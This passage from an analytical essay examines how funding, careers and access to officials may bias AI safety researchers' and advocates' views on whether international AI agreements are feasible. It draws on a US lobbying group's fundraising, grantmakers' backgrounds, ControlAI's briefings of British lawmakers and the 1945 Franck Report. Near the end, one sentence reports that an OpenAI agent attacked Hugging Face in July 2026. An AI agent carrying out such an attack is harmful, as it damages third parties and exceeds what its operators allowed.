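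Other people turn down money. In the 2026 discussion, one participant said they could probably earn ten times as much by helping to make AI more capable, but wanted to stay alive much more than they wanted a few million dollars. People who have made that choice are poor examples of greed, but their identity could still influence their judgment, since someone who has given up a fortune to work on alignment has an unusually strong reason to believe that the work was worth it.

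### The missing link to judgment

No study seems to have tested whether pay, shares or a funder's preferences change what researchers think is feasible. The cases of people who resisted such incentives are too few to show how often others give in to them.

Anthropic's share offering provides a way to test whether employees' financial stakes affect their judgments of what is feasible. Employees who joined a year apart may hold shares of very different value even if they do the same work. Researchers could ask them how much extra effort would improve the chances of an international agreement, and compare their answers with the size of their holdings. Early employees may have joined because they were unusually worried about AI or unusually hopeful about the company, so the comparison would need to account for this. Asking the same people again after they sell would help, because selling changes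 their financial stake but not their reasons for joining.

Fellowships offer a similar way to test whether training and careers affect researchers' judgments. When a programme accepts fewer than 5% of its applicants, the lowest-ranked applicants it admits are probably very similar to the highest-ranked ones it rejects. If the two groups judge the feasibility of coordination similarly when they apply but differently two years later, the programme or the career it leads to would be the most likely cause.

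## Incentives of policy researchers and advocates

An organisation that raises money for AI policy work has the same reason to sound hopeful about policy as an alignment laboratory has to sound hopeful about alignment. If its donors decide that governments will never act, it will lose funding and its staff will need other jobs. Policy researchers also have more influence when people think governments can do something about AI, because people then want advice on what governments should do.

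Fundraising appeals are a good place to look for this incentive. In May 2025, Jason Green-Lowe asked for donations to the Center for AI Policy, a ten-person group he led that lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws. He reported 406 meetings with congressional offices in less than two years and said the group had improved three draft bills. None of the bills passed, which he attributed to an exceptionally unproductive Congress. That explanation is convenient for a lobbyist, but that Congress did pass very few laws.

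But when a reader asked why donors had turned his group down, Green-Lowe agreed that it would most likely fail. He mentioned a co-founder who had left in 2024, partly because political change had turned out to be harder than expected. He still argued that with so much at stake even a small chance was worth pursuing, the same "hard but worth trying" attitude toward work on Congress that some researchers have toward alignment.

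Like a funded alignment researcher, a policy fundraiser has more to gain from overrating tractability than from promising success, and donors can hardly check estimates of tractability. If a donor covered the group's minimum budget of $1.6 million for a year, Congress's record wouldn't show whether the money had raised the chance of a strong law by two percentage points or not at all.

A lawyer who commented on an article in Transformer thought that people in AI safety often tailor their accounts of impact to a particular funder, who may want a certain number of people to move into the field or a certain number of company practices to change. The lawyer worried that researchers who depend on such targets may lose the ability to judge whether their work matters.

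### What officials will listen to

Officials reward advocates for making more modest proposals. When the Center for AI Policy raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research with congressional staff, the usual result was "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", according to Green-Lowe. When it proposed mandatory security audits, offices invited it back to meet more senior people and suggest changes to their bills. He thought a global moratorium would probably protect people better than audits if governments enacted and enforced it, but he saw no way for his group to bring one about, so it didn't ask for one.

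The blank stares are evidence about Congress, but they also threaten any organisation that depends on getting meetings. It is therefore hard to say whether he was learning about Congress or trying to keep his access to it. People who have permanently left lobbying would be worth asking, because they saw the same reactions and no longer need the meetings.

He brings up international agreements in his appeal mainly to answer an objection about China. He supports binding agreements and expects them to be easier to negotiate once the United States regulates its own companies. Like Grace, he rejects the assumption that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. Anyone who inferred his opinion of treaties from his group's priorities would have underestimated his interest in them.

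The general argument for modest proposals comes from *tlevin's shortform*, a series of short posts by someone who used to help run AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT. A radical proposal can make its supporters and their allies look unreasonable, whereas a small change is hard to reverse and makes the next step smaller. tlevin acknowledges that there may be little systematic evidence either way. In the discussion that followed, tlevin's example of a useful small change was the reporting rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which put a government office in charge of collecting information about advanced models. The order did not outlast Biden's presidency. Green-Lowe concludes from this that advocates should seek laws, which Congress rarely repeals, not that they should ask for more.

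Another participant in that discussion had asked between 20 and 40 policymakers what annoyed them about meetings. They disliked visitors who didn't understand why something couldn't happen, for instance because a particular committee had to approve it first. None said that visitors' ideas were too radical. Policymakers may not be the best judges of what puts them off, but if they are right, advocates have been trying to protect their reputations by not seeming radical, when the greater risk was not understanding the constraints policymakers face.

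Gabriel Alfour, who devised the lobbying plan of the campaign group ControlAI, makes a stronger version of this argument in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026). Experts had warned ControlAI that politicians would not tolerate hearing about extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation. It briefed more than 150 British lawmakers on these topics anyway, and 112 signed a statement of support. One reader counted only 35 members of the House of Commons among the signatories, about 5% of the House, and noted that 33 had recently signed an unrelated motion about chatbots. Of five signatories the reader looked up, only one had spoken publicly about superintelligence. The signatures show that ControlAI could speak frankly and still have access to Parliament, but they are weak evidence that its frankness changed what members will do.

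People at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) report similar experiences. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, its president, Soares, says that officials he has met since mid-2023 responded far better to direct talk about superintelligence than to safer subjects such as deepfakes. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* adds that listeners notice a speaker's embarrassment, so people who treat their own fears as shameful teach others to do the same.

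These accounts conflict with Green-Lowe's less than they seem to. He talked openly to Congress about catastrophic risks, but proposing a particular remedy ended his meetings. The statement that ControlAI's lawmakers signed asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which is closer to his audits than to a moratorium. Officials will apparently listen to someone who says AI could kill everyone, but may be less willing to listen if the same person proposes that everyone stop building it. However, each of these witnesses runs or works for an organisation whose strategy depends on being right about this.

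Advocates' reputations may matter more because many officials know little about AI. The head of CeSIA writes in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that the typical senior policymaker they meet doesn't yet know that serious people think there is a big problem. An official who knows this little can't easily judge an argument about AI, and has to rely on their impression of the person making it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a field that long preferred closed-door access to policymakers over public campaigning. People who have spent years gaining that access have more to lose by sounding strange.

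The 1950s American debate over banning nuclear tests is a precedent. Scientists who wanted a ban for moral reasons found that they had to support nuclear deterrence to influence policy, according to a history quoted by a reader of an essay by Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere but did not limit the weapons themselves.

### Two meanings of slowing down

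In a 2023 online debate about whether to pause AI, a forum user described a mismatch similar to the one participants in the 2019 discussion had noticed, but between different groups. The user had talked to about five policy people in or close to government, who mainly wanted to keep companies from skimping on safety. By contrast, technical alignment people and policy researchers at organisations close to effective altruism talked about getting governments to slow, limit or stop AI development worldwide.

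In 2019, governance researchers had the milder measures in mind. Judging by five conversations, many policy researchers had adopted the technical researchers' view by 2023, while people who dealt with officials still held the older one. Policy researchers and policy staff presumably have similar degrees, so their training doesn't explain this difference well. Their audiences might explain it, and so might selection, since another user replied that government suits a particular kind of person and that a sense of futility is pervasive there.

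In the user's account, the policy people who knew government best were talking about something much smaller than international coordination. That is at odds with expecting policy people to champion it.

### Three researchers for every advocate

The fundraising appeal was the first of seven posts in *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), in which Green-Lowe argues that AI safety funders pay for too much policy research and too little advocacy. To support this, he used organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles to sort people who work on US AI governance by job title. He split managers' time between research and advocacy, and divided support staff in proportion. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

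He left out his own staff because he expected them to lose their jobs, and left out Epoch AI because it mostly forecasts AI progress. Neither choice matters much. What researchers do with their time matters a great deal more:

| Change to the count | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6 |
| Add his own ten staff as advocates | 3.1 |
| Add Epoch AI's 22 staff as researchers | 4.0 |
| Researchers spend 10% of their time on advocacy, at half the effectiveness | 2.8 |
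| Researchers spend 30% of their time on advocacy, at full effectiveness | 1.2 |

Green-Lowe made the 10% assumption himself and calls it somewhat generous. He thinks part-time advocates get too little practice and often lack the temperament for advocacy, and that many researchers mistake publishing a paper for reaching a policymaker. He may be right, but he had no data on how researchers spend their time.

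Readers can't check the classification either, because he hasn't published the list. He shares it only with people he trusts, since some organisations that work on catastrophic risk want to look like ordinary think tanks and avoid attacks from politicians. Their caution, which he thinks is misguided, is some of the better evidence in his series that a mainstream reputation is valuable in Washington.

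He argues that the ratio is wrong by analogy with building houses, where a surveyor is very useful if there are a thousand builders but nearly useless if there is only one. He thinks AI policy research is like surveying because it changes companies' behaviour only by helping someone else. He ranks work by how far it is from changing that behaviour: passing a law is at level 0, lobbying for it at level 1, drafting it at level 2, commenting on a proposal at level 3 and theorising at level 4. He places much governance research at level 4, and lists eleven policies that researchers proposed, often years ago, but nobody has drafted in detail.

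Suppose, following the analogy, that there are A advocates and R researchers, and that each researcher makes every advocate more effective by a fraction e. Their total output is then A × (1 + eR). One more advocate adds 1 + eR, and one more researcher adds eA. If there are at least as many researchers as advocates, the extra advocate adds more, however large e is. So Green-Lowe is right if research works only through advocates and if the fifty-seventh advocate achieves as much as the first. Both assumptions are doubtful, because some officials read research themselves and some funders worry that advocacy groups compete for the same few meetings.

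Someone who catalogues the risks of freely downloadable AI models can publish the result and apply for the next grant whether or not Congress acts. An advocate who makes no progress on policy has a harder time getting more funding. Advocates therefore probably have the strongest incentive to present policy as tractable. By Green-Lowe's figures, they are about a fifth of the people working on US AI governance.

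### Who decides on the grants

Green-Lowe suspected that funders favour research because most of them used to be researchers. To test this, he looked up the careers of the people who evaluate AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

He counted a person as a full political expert only after several years of full-time work in politics or government that included trying to persuade people. He gave half weight to doubtful cases and to people with about two to four years of political advocacy, and 15% weight to people with roughly one year. He did not count policy research at a think tank as political experience, even in Washington.

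| Background | People | Weight as political experts | Weight as researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear political expertise | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Close calls | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Some incidental political experience | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mainly research | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 31 | 5 | 19 |

(The close calls include posts that Longview had not yet filled. Three of the ten people with incidental experience also count as half a researcher each.)

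This gives 3.8 researchers for each political expert, but other reasonable weights give very different ratios. The ratio falls to 2.2 if all the close calls are political experts and rises to 8.6 if they are all researchers. Counting only the clear cases gives 15 to one. If everyone with any political experience counts as a political expert, there are 16 of them and 15 people whose background is mainly research.

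The weights are also stricter for politics than for research. Green-Lowe counted a few recent graduates as full researchers because he reasoned that universities had shaped most of their experience, but he counted someone with a year in politics as 15% of an expert. A fairer standard would narrow the gap between the two counts but probably not close it, because he found only one person among the five funders with an unmistakable career in political advocacy.

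Green-Lowe infers that grantmakers find it easier to understand and appreciate work like their own. They consult outsiders about politics, but he thinks some of these outsiders are junior people who happen to be friends. He adds that grantmakers can ignore a consultant without the consequences they would face for overruling a manager. In 2016, Open Philanthropy warned that its own approach risked leaving many decisions to an insulated group of people who reinforce each other's views.

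Critics explain technical researchers' neglect of politics in the same way, and their explanation has the same weakness. People with research backgrounds fund a lot of research, but that may be because funders who had already decided to support research hired people who know about it. Researchers could test this by checking whether a funder's grants changed after it hired political staff. This should now be possible, since Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025 and Longview advertised for a policy expert that June, but nobody seems to have tried.

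A comparison of the five funders slightly supports Green-Lowe's argument. Four of them declined to fund his group in 2025. The exception was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported the group more than once and which he rates above average for political expertise. But Jaan Tallinn, who provides much of that fund's money, needs little persuasion from political staff that advocacy is worth funding.

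The timing counts against his claim that grantmakers' careers explain the refusals. In 2024, several donors made six-figure donations to his group after a half-hour call. In 2025, its income fell by more than half. Career concerns would probably have made money hard to raise in 2024 too, unless that year's donors were mostly individuals who decided for themselves.

### What the funders may have been thinking

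Green-Lowe had a stake in the argument, because his group was weeks from running out of money when he began the series. It has since closed. Several of the funders corrected factual errors in a draft of his post about the census, but he says none answered the post's main criticism.

One reader of Green-Lowe's appeal thought donors should be wary of an organisation that all the other major funders had passed over. The reader wrote that funders often have private information and good reasons not to publish criticism, and that outsiders can't see whether a lobbying group is offending people or crowding out better groups. Green-Lowe replied that he would have accepted such a judgment if anyone had given him details. One major donor had told him it tried to measure how much good a group's favoured laws would do and how close they had come to passing. He thought his group should have done well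 by that measure, because the laws it favoured would do so much good if they passed.

A former member of his staff later wrote a more critical account. People familiar with the funders blamed the group's own mistakes, above all hiring too quickly and putting people in the wrong jobs, and the writer came to give these mistakes more weight. The writer also assumed at first that funders opposed advocacy, but came to think that they held it to a very high standard. The funders feared that a clumsy group could turn AI safety into a partisan issue or help to pass a bad law that would last for decades, whereas weak research usually just wastes money. A funder staffed largely by former aides to senators might fear such harm even more.

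The law also makes advocacy harder to fund. Donations to American groups that mainly lobby aren't tax-deductible, and many foundations and company matching schemes can't give to these groups at all. The former staff member was 90% confident that between 1% and 15% of AI safety money goes to direct advocacy. The law would hold that share down somewhat even if the grantmakers had had different careers.

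The nearest thing to a public reply from Open Philanthropy is a general statement about its grants in *lukeprog's quick takes*, written by someone who worked there. It doesn't discuss the Center for AI Policy. It points out that the organisation has limited money, staff and knowledge, that it can't do some useful things, and that a refusal to fund something reveals nothing about the reason. One reader suspected that Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of the money, would not pay for right-of-centre policy work in the United States. If so, the donor's preferences ruled out some political work before any grantmaker's background could affect the decision.

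### Money, think tanks and AI companies

Policy researchers' independence depends on how they are funded as well as on who funds them. Some American think tanks have endowed positions similar to university chairs. The Heritage Foundation, for example, has a fellowship named after Chung Ju-Yung, the founder of Hyundai. An endowment pays for a position in advance, so the person who holds it doesn't have to please a funder every year. Most people in AI policy work for much younger organisations that depend on grants. If grants influence what these people say, endowed fellows should be more willing than grant-funded ones to call for a treaty when they think one is needed.

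Fear of losing future funding can also affect people a funder has never paid. *Science under threat* (2026) examined what happened after a ban on certain words in research funded by the US National Science Foundation. Economists and other researchers who post working papers used the words less, particularly on gender, race and the environment, and papers funded by the foundation did not drive the decline. The study concludes that researchers were censoring themselves, perhaps to protect their careers and future grants. A policy researcher could stop using the word "pause" for the same reason, without any funder asking. But the study measured only what people wrote, and their beliefs may not have changed.

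In a comment on Green-Lowe's appeal, one reader suggested that the big funders avoid groups that might really slow AI because most of these funders own shares in AI companies or are close to people who do. The reader wasn't confident that this had affected the Center for AI Policy. Tallinn doesn't fit the theory well, since he invested early in Anthropic and still funded groups that want to slow AI down. In a later discussion, another reader suggested that funders may be entirely sincere but choose staff and grantees who share their trust in the companies, which would shape funding through selection, without anyone involved feeling pressure.

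Another reader, who worked in government relations, blamed articles in Politico and elsewhere that linked advocacy groups to their wealthy backers for making it riskier for well-known donors to support lobbying in Washington. Opponents of safety advocates can use such stories to cut off the advocates' funding without changing anyone's mind about AI.

Companies can also influence policy experts who take no money from them or their shareholders. Meta alone spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, about fifteen times the Center for AI Policy's annual budget. If the industry persuades officials that even mandatory testing is extreme, policy researchers who want those officials to see them as realistic will ask for less, and may sincerely report that nothing more is feasible.

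### Hopeful about policy, quiet about treaties

Policy researchers and advocates face pressure from donors, who want to hear that policy work can achieve something, and from officials, who want proposals they could support this year. The easiest way to satisfy both is to be optimistic about modest domestic measures and say little about treaties or pauses. A few organisations, such as ControlAI, have supporters who want bold proposals and can benefit from the opposite approach.

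Policy incentives therefore only partly resemble technical ones. Both give people a reason to overrate their own work, and under the selection model, people in policy would do so even without the incentive. But most jobs in AI policy are not in international coordination. Someone who drafts audit rules for Congress competes with treaty campaigners for funding, much as an alignment researcher does, and also has a reputation for realism to protect, so they have some career reason to underrate treaties and none to overrate them.

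These incentives make it harder to use policy researchers' views as a standard for judging whether technical alignment researchers are too pessimistic. If both groups call an international agreement hopeless, they may have reached that conclusion from different evidence, or the alignment researchers may have taken their view from someone they know in policy. A survey could help by asking policy researchers about domestic audits and international limits separately, and by comparing the answers of those who need access to officials with the answers of those who don't.

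## Cases in which technical people took up politics

The scientists who built the atomic bomb are a clear counterexample to the idea that technical training makes people give up on politics. In June 1945, five weeks before the first nuclear test, a committee of seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, urged their government to seek international control of nuclear weapons. The physicist James Franck chaired the committee, which included Leo Szilard and Glenn Seaborg. *The Franck Report* (1945) called control "a difficult problem, but we think it to be soluble". Critics say that AI researchers take this attitude to alignment but not to political problems.

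### The atomic scientists

Franck and colleagues wrote that they did not presume to speak with authority on international policy. They left the details to statesmen and lawyers, and mostly offered ideas about inspection. The simplest was to ration uranium ore. An international board would station agents at the mines and allow each country too little ore to make bombs, though this would also rule out nuclear power. If countries trusted each other more, they could agree to allow unlimited production but account for every pound of uranium. They might also have to dilute their purified uranium so that making it usable in bombs would take two or three years. The scientists thought a promise on paper alone would be worthless, and that any country that obstructed the inspectors should count as having left the agreement.

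They took a simpler view of governments, expecting every country, including the Soviet Union, to find nuclear war so abhorrent that "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" could prevent a deal.

The scientists also wanted to stop a surprise nuclear attack on Japan. They argued that if a treaty was possible, a surprise attack would destroy the trust the treaty needed. If a treaty was impossible, the United States should hide the bomb for as long as it could, to extend its lead before the arms race began. Because both assumptions led to the same advice, a reader may suspect that the scientists decided on the advice first. But they could also oppose the attack without exaggerating the chances of a treaty, so their optimism is harder to explain as motivated reasoning.

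The next plan came from a more varied group. In January 1946 a government committee under Dean Acheson, a lawyer and the second most senior official in the State Department, appointed five consultants. Robert Oppenheimer was the only physicist. The others were the head of a public power company, the president of a telephone company and senior managers from Monsanto and General Electric. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) write that they at first found the problem so daunting that they expected only to list some options. After seven weeks of visiting laboratories and questioning experts, they agreed on a plan, and thought that others who studied the facts as closely would become more hopeful too.

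This is a rough version of the briefing test that would help separate ignorance from other causes of pessimism, and learning more made people more hopeful. However, they had mainly learned about mines, factories and the physics of bombs. The government had also told them to aim for international control, and they deliberately put off the problem of getting other countries to agree until later negotiations. They became confident that the plan would work if countries adopted it, which is different from being confident that countries would adopt it.

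Under the plan, an international authority would carry out the dangerous activities, such as producing bomb material, and leave safer ones to individual countries. Acheson's committee thought this would provide far more security than having inspectors police national programmes. The United States would give up its monopoly in stages and could keep making bombs for a period that the plan did not specify.

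President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added penalties for violators that no great power could veto. The Baruch Plan would have opened Soviet territory to outsiders while the Americans still had bombs. The Soviet Union instead wanted countries to ban and destroy nuclear weapons before they agreed on inspection, which would have removed the American advantage. At the end of 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan was never adopted, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

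Franck and his colleagues were right about how long the American monopoly would last. They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima, though spies had helped. Acheson's committee, which included two eminent scientists and the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, seriously doubted in March 1946 that any country except Britain or Canada could build a bomb within five years, but the Soviet Union did so in less than three and a half.

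Franck and colleagues did much worse on some other technical questions. They expected a bomb as powerful as 20,000 tons of TNT to be possible in ten years, but the United States dropped one on Nagasaki two months later. They also thought that, without an agreement, the only real protection would be to scatter American cities and industry across the countryside. They doubted that fear of retaliation would prevent an attack, partly because aircraft would have to deliver the bombs. Submarine-launched missiles later made retaliation much more certain.

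Their political judgment looks naive about Stalin's motives. Within weeks of Hiroshima he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, so distrust was probably not the only obstacle to agreement, and he may simply have wanted the weapon. George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, had warned in September 1945 that nothing in Soviet history suggested its leaders would hesitate to use atomic power against the United States if they expected to gain from it. But diplomats and politicians were also divided. Acheson supported the consultants' plan, and Henry Stimson, a lawyer who was then Secretary of War, had wanted to approach the Soviet Union directly.

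The failure of one plan is also weak evidence about whether a problem is tractable. Five consultants working for seven weeks was a small effort compared with the arms race they hoped to prevent, so even a small chance of success could have justified the attempt. Some of their ideas also survived. Since 1957 the International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites and checked countries' accounts of their nuclear material, much as Franck and colleagues suggested, although the countries that already have bombs have kept them. Vaynman (2005), writing for the Carnegie Endowment sixty years after the Franck committee, still considered the committee's questions about controlling nuclear material and restraining an arms race unresolved.

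The atomic scientists show that technical people don't always despair of politics, but we can't tell from a committee of seven what the thousands of other scientists and engineers on the project thought. The seven also felt responsible for a weapon they had helped create, which may have made them unusually willing to take up politics.

### Weinberg's technological fix

Alvin Weinberg, a nuclear physicist who had worked in the same Chicago laboratory during the war, came closer to the view that critics attribute to AI researchers. By 1966 he was running Oak Ridge National Laboratory. *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (Weinberg, 1966) argued that social problems are harder than technical ones because solving them means persuading many people to change their behaviour, while a technical solution needs far fewer decisions. Organising the Manhattan Project, for instance, was relatively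 simple once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy.

He therefore asked how often a "technological fix" could get round a social problem without changing anyone's attitudes. One of his examples was the intrauterine device, which a woman has to accept only once, while the contraceptive pill requires her to stay motivated every day. Another was desalination, which lets Californians keep their lawns, whereas persuading them to use less water is slow and uncertain. His boldest example was the hydrogen bomb, which he thought had done more for peace than religious leaders had, because it left governments with no rational alternative to peace. Franck and colleagues had seen an international agreement as the best hope of avoiding nuclear war, whereas Weinberg gave the hydrogen bomb much of the credit for avoiding it.

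He was more careful than this summary suggests. He called the peace that the bomb imposed "metastable", meaning it could hold for a while and then collapse. He accepted that technological fixes often create new problems and need political action to take effect, and he concluded that "technology will never replace social engineering". He thought technology's main contribution was to buy time for social change. Many alignment researchers could accept that conclusion and still support a treaty.

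In *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (2018), the historian Sean Johnston found that Weinberg was guarded about technological fixes when writing for social scientists and optimistic when speaking to engineering graduates. If other speakers did the same, young engineers would have heard the case for technology more often than its limits. Training could plausibly create a bias this way, but Johnston's finding covers only what Weinberg told the graduates, and many of them may not have believed it.

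Weinberg also had an institutional interest in the argument. He directed Oak Ridge, one of the largest government laboratories, and he ended the article by asking the government to put its laboratories to work on social problems. Oak Ridge was already researching his main proposal, desalination with very large nuclear reactors. He had little doubt that huge plants would appear on many dry coasts within ten to twenty years. Desalination did spread, but nuclear desalination has remained rare, which counts against his claim that the feasibility of a technology is relatively easy to judge.

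Newberry's later encyclopedia article, *Technological Fix*, adds that social problems such as crime and poverty are broad, poorly defined and always changing. Alignment also looks like this in some ways. Researchers disagree about what would count as success, nobody has a reliable test for systems much more capable than people, and the systems change every few months. Using mathematics and computers doesn't make alignment a well-defined problem like desalinating water.

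Weinberg's test, the number of decisions that a solution requires, doesn't clearly favour alignment either. If someone invented a reliable alignment method, every developer of dangerous systems would still have to use it, including careless ones and those who thought it too expensive. An agreement between the United States and China might need the consent of only a few dozen people, at least at first. It would be more like Roosevelt's decision than like persuading millions of Californians to take shorter showers. The comparison would change if dangerous AI became cheap enough for thousands of groups to build, because a treaty would then have to restrain them all. But those groups would also have to be persuaded to use a safe design, unless it was also the cheapest.

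### Briefing British lawmakers

A recent campaign in Britain by the group ControlAI tested whether politicians will take the danger from AI seriously. Grace had found strangers fairly easy to convince, but lawmakers have reputations to protect. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament and went ahead despite warnings not to mention extinction.

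García Martínez, who led the briefings, held 140 introductory meetings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 with lawmakers and the rest with their staff. About 42% were with members of the House of Commons, 35% with members of the House of Lords and 22% with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. More than 100 lawmakers had signed by February, and *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza, puts the total at 125 by 5 May. Ninety-three of them sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so about 7% of the Commons had signed.

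The lawmakers signed a fairly modest statement. It notes that prominent scientists and company heads want to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. The signatories ask the British government to keep its promise to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Signing didn't commit them to a ban, a treaty or a vote for any particular bill.

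According to lgonza, about 48.5% of lawmakers who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. By May ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings. Even if all of these had been first meetings with such lawmakers, they would have produced only about 78 signatures, so more than a third of the supporters must have signed some other way, for instance by email. García Martínez reports that the first ten or so were the hardest to win, and that after 40 or 50 the campaign began to spread through introductions and the example of colleagues. Someone who had stopped at five signatures might reasonably have concluded that politicians couldn't be persuaded. The same effort evidently achieved much more later, so a single estimate of tractability would have been misleading.

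ControlAI is reporting on its own work, and lgonza's assessment is only slightly more independent. Its authors disclose that they belong to a community that some ControlAI staff founded, used figures from ControlAI and let the group comment on a draft. Outsiders can check the number of supporters because the group publishes their names, but they can't easily check how many meetings changed someone's mind. Lawmakers who agree to a meeting are also probably more open to the message than those who ignore the invitation.

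lgonza compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and found that it had gained supporters unusually quickly for its size. But ministers, not backbenchers, run the government, and they held at least 530 documented meetings about AI with industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The most successful campaign in the comparison, which led to Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, had the backing of 412 MPs and about 200,000 letter writers.

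Lawmakers have since supported much stronger demands. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. It would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain and oblige the government to seek a global ban (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). More than 70 members of the two houses, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and pursue an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). That is surprisingly many, given that only 93 had signed the milder statement by May. The Center for AI Policy had earlier met blank stares in Congress when it proposed a pause. But the British government rejected Sobel's bill, and private members' bills rarely become law without its support.

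Burnham did take up part of the idea. In September he said Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to broker a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). In October his government was still struggling to agree how far its own rules should go, according to Breese (*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026). On 19 November Ben Lake, a ControlAI supporter, led the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI (previewed in Davies, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, 2026).

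On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must remain in control of AI. He proposed four principles: control at every level, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and using AI for good. None of them limits how capable AI may become. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), a transcript published by the MP Liam Byrne, Burnham attributes his intervention to conversations with AI companies and other leaders and to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute had warned him that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control it. By his account, much of the persuasion came from organisations that employ many technical experts.

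ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office, which may have made Burnham more receptive, but events also helped change his position. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) describes politicians' alarm after OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face in July. Burnham also told the committee that Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. It is impossible to say how much of the change ControlAI caused. A better test would be to brief a random half of the lawmakers willing to meet, then compare what both halves said and did before briefing the rest.

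García Martínez has heard technical researchers say that their training makes them unsuited to talking to lawmakers. Like the head of CeSIA, she replies that colleagues with technical backgrounds do it well, though those colleagues also chose the work. An acquaintance who was about to start a campaign told her that studying political science "didn't prepare me for this at all". If that is common, researchers who know little about politics might learn more from a few dozen meetings with politicians than from a degree.

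Winning over British lawmakers is still much easier than getting rival governments to agree. Des Browne, a former defence secretary who supports ControlAI's campaign, argues in a commentary for a defence think tank that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree on a ban (Browne, 2026). Franck and colleagues expected a shared fear of nuclear war to have a similar effect, but it didn't stop Stalin from building a bomb. Browne's argument is stronger than theirs if leaders believe that superintelligence would escape everyone's control, because a state can control the bombs it builds. But a leader who expects their own engineers to solve alignment in time would have much the same reason to race as Stalin did.
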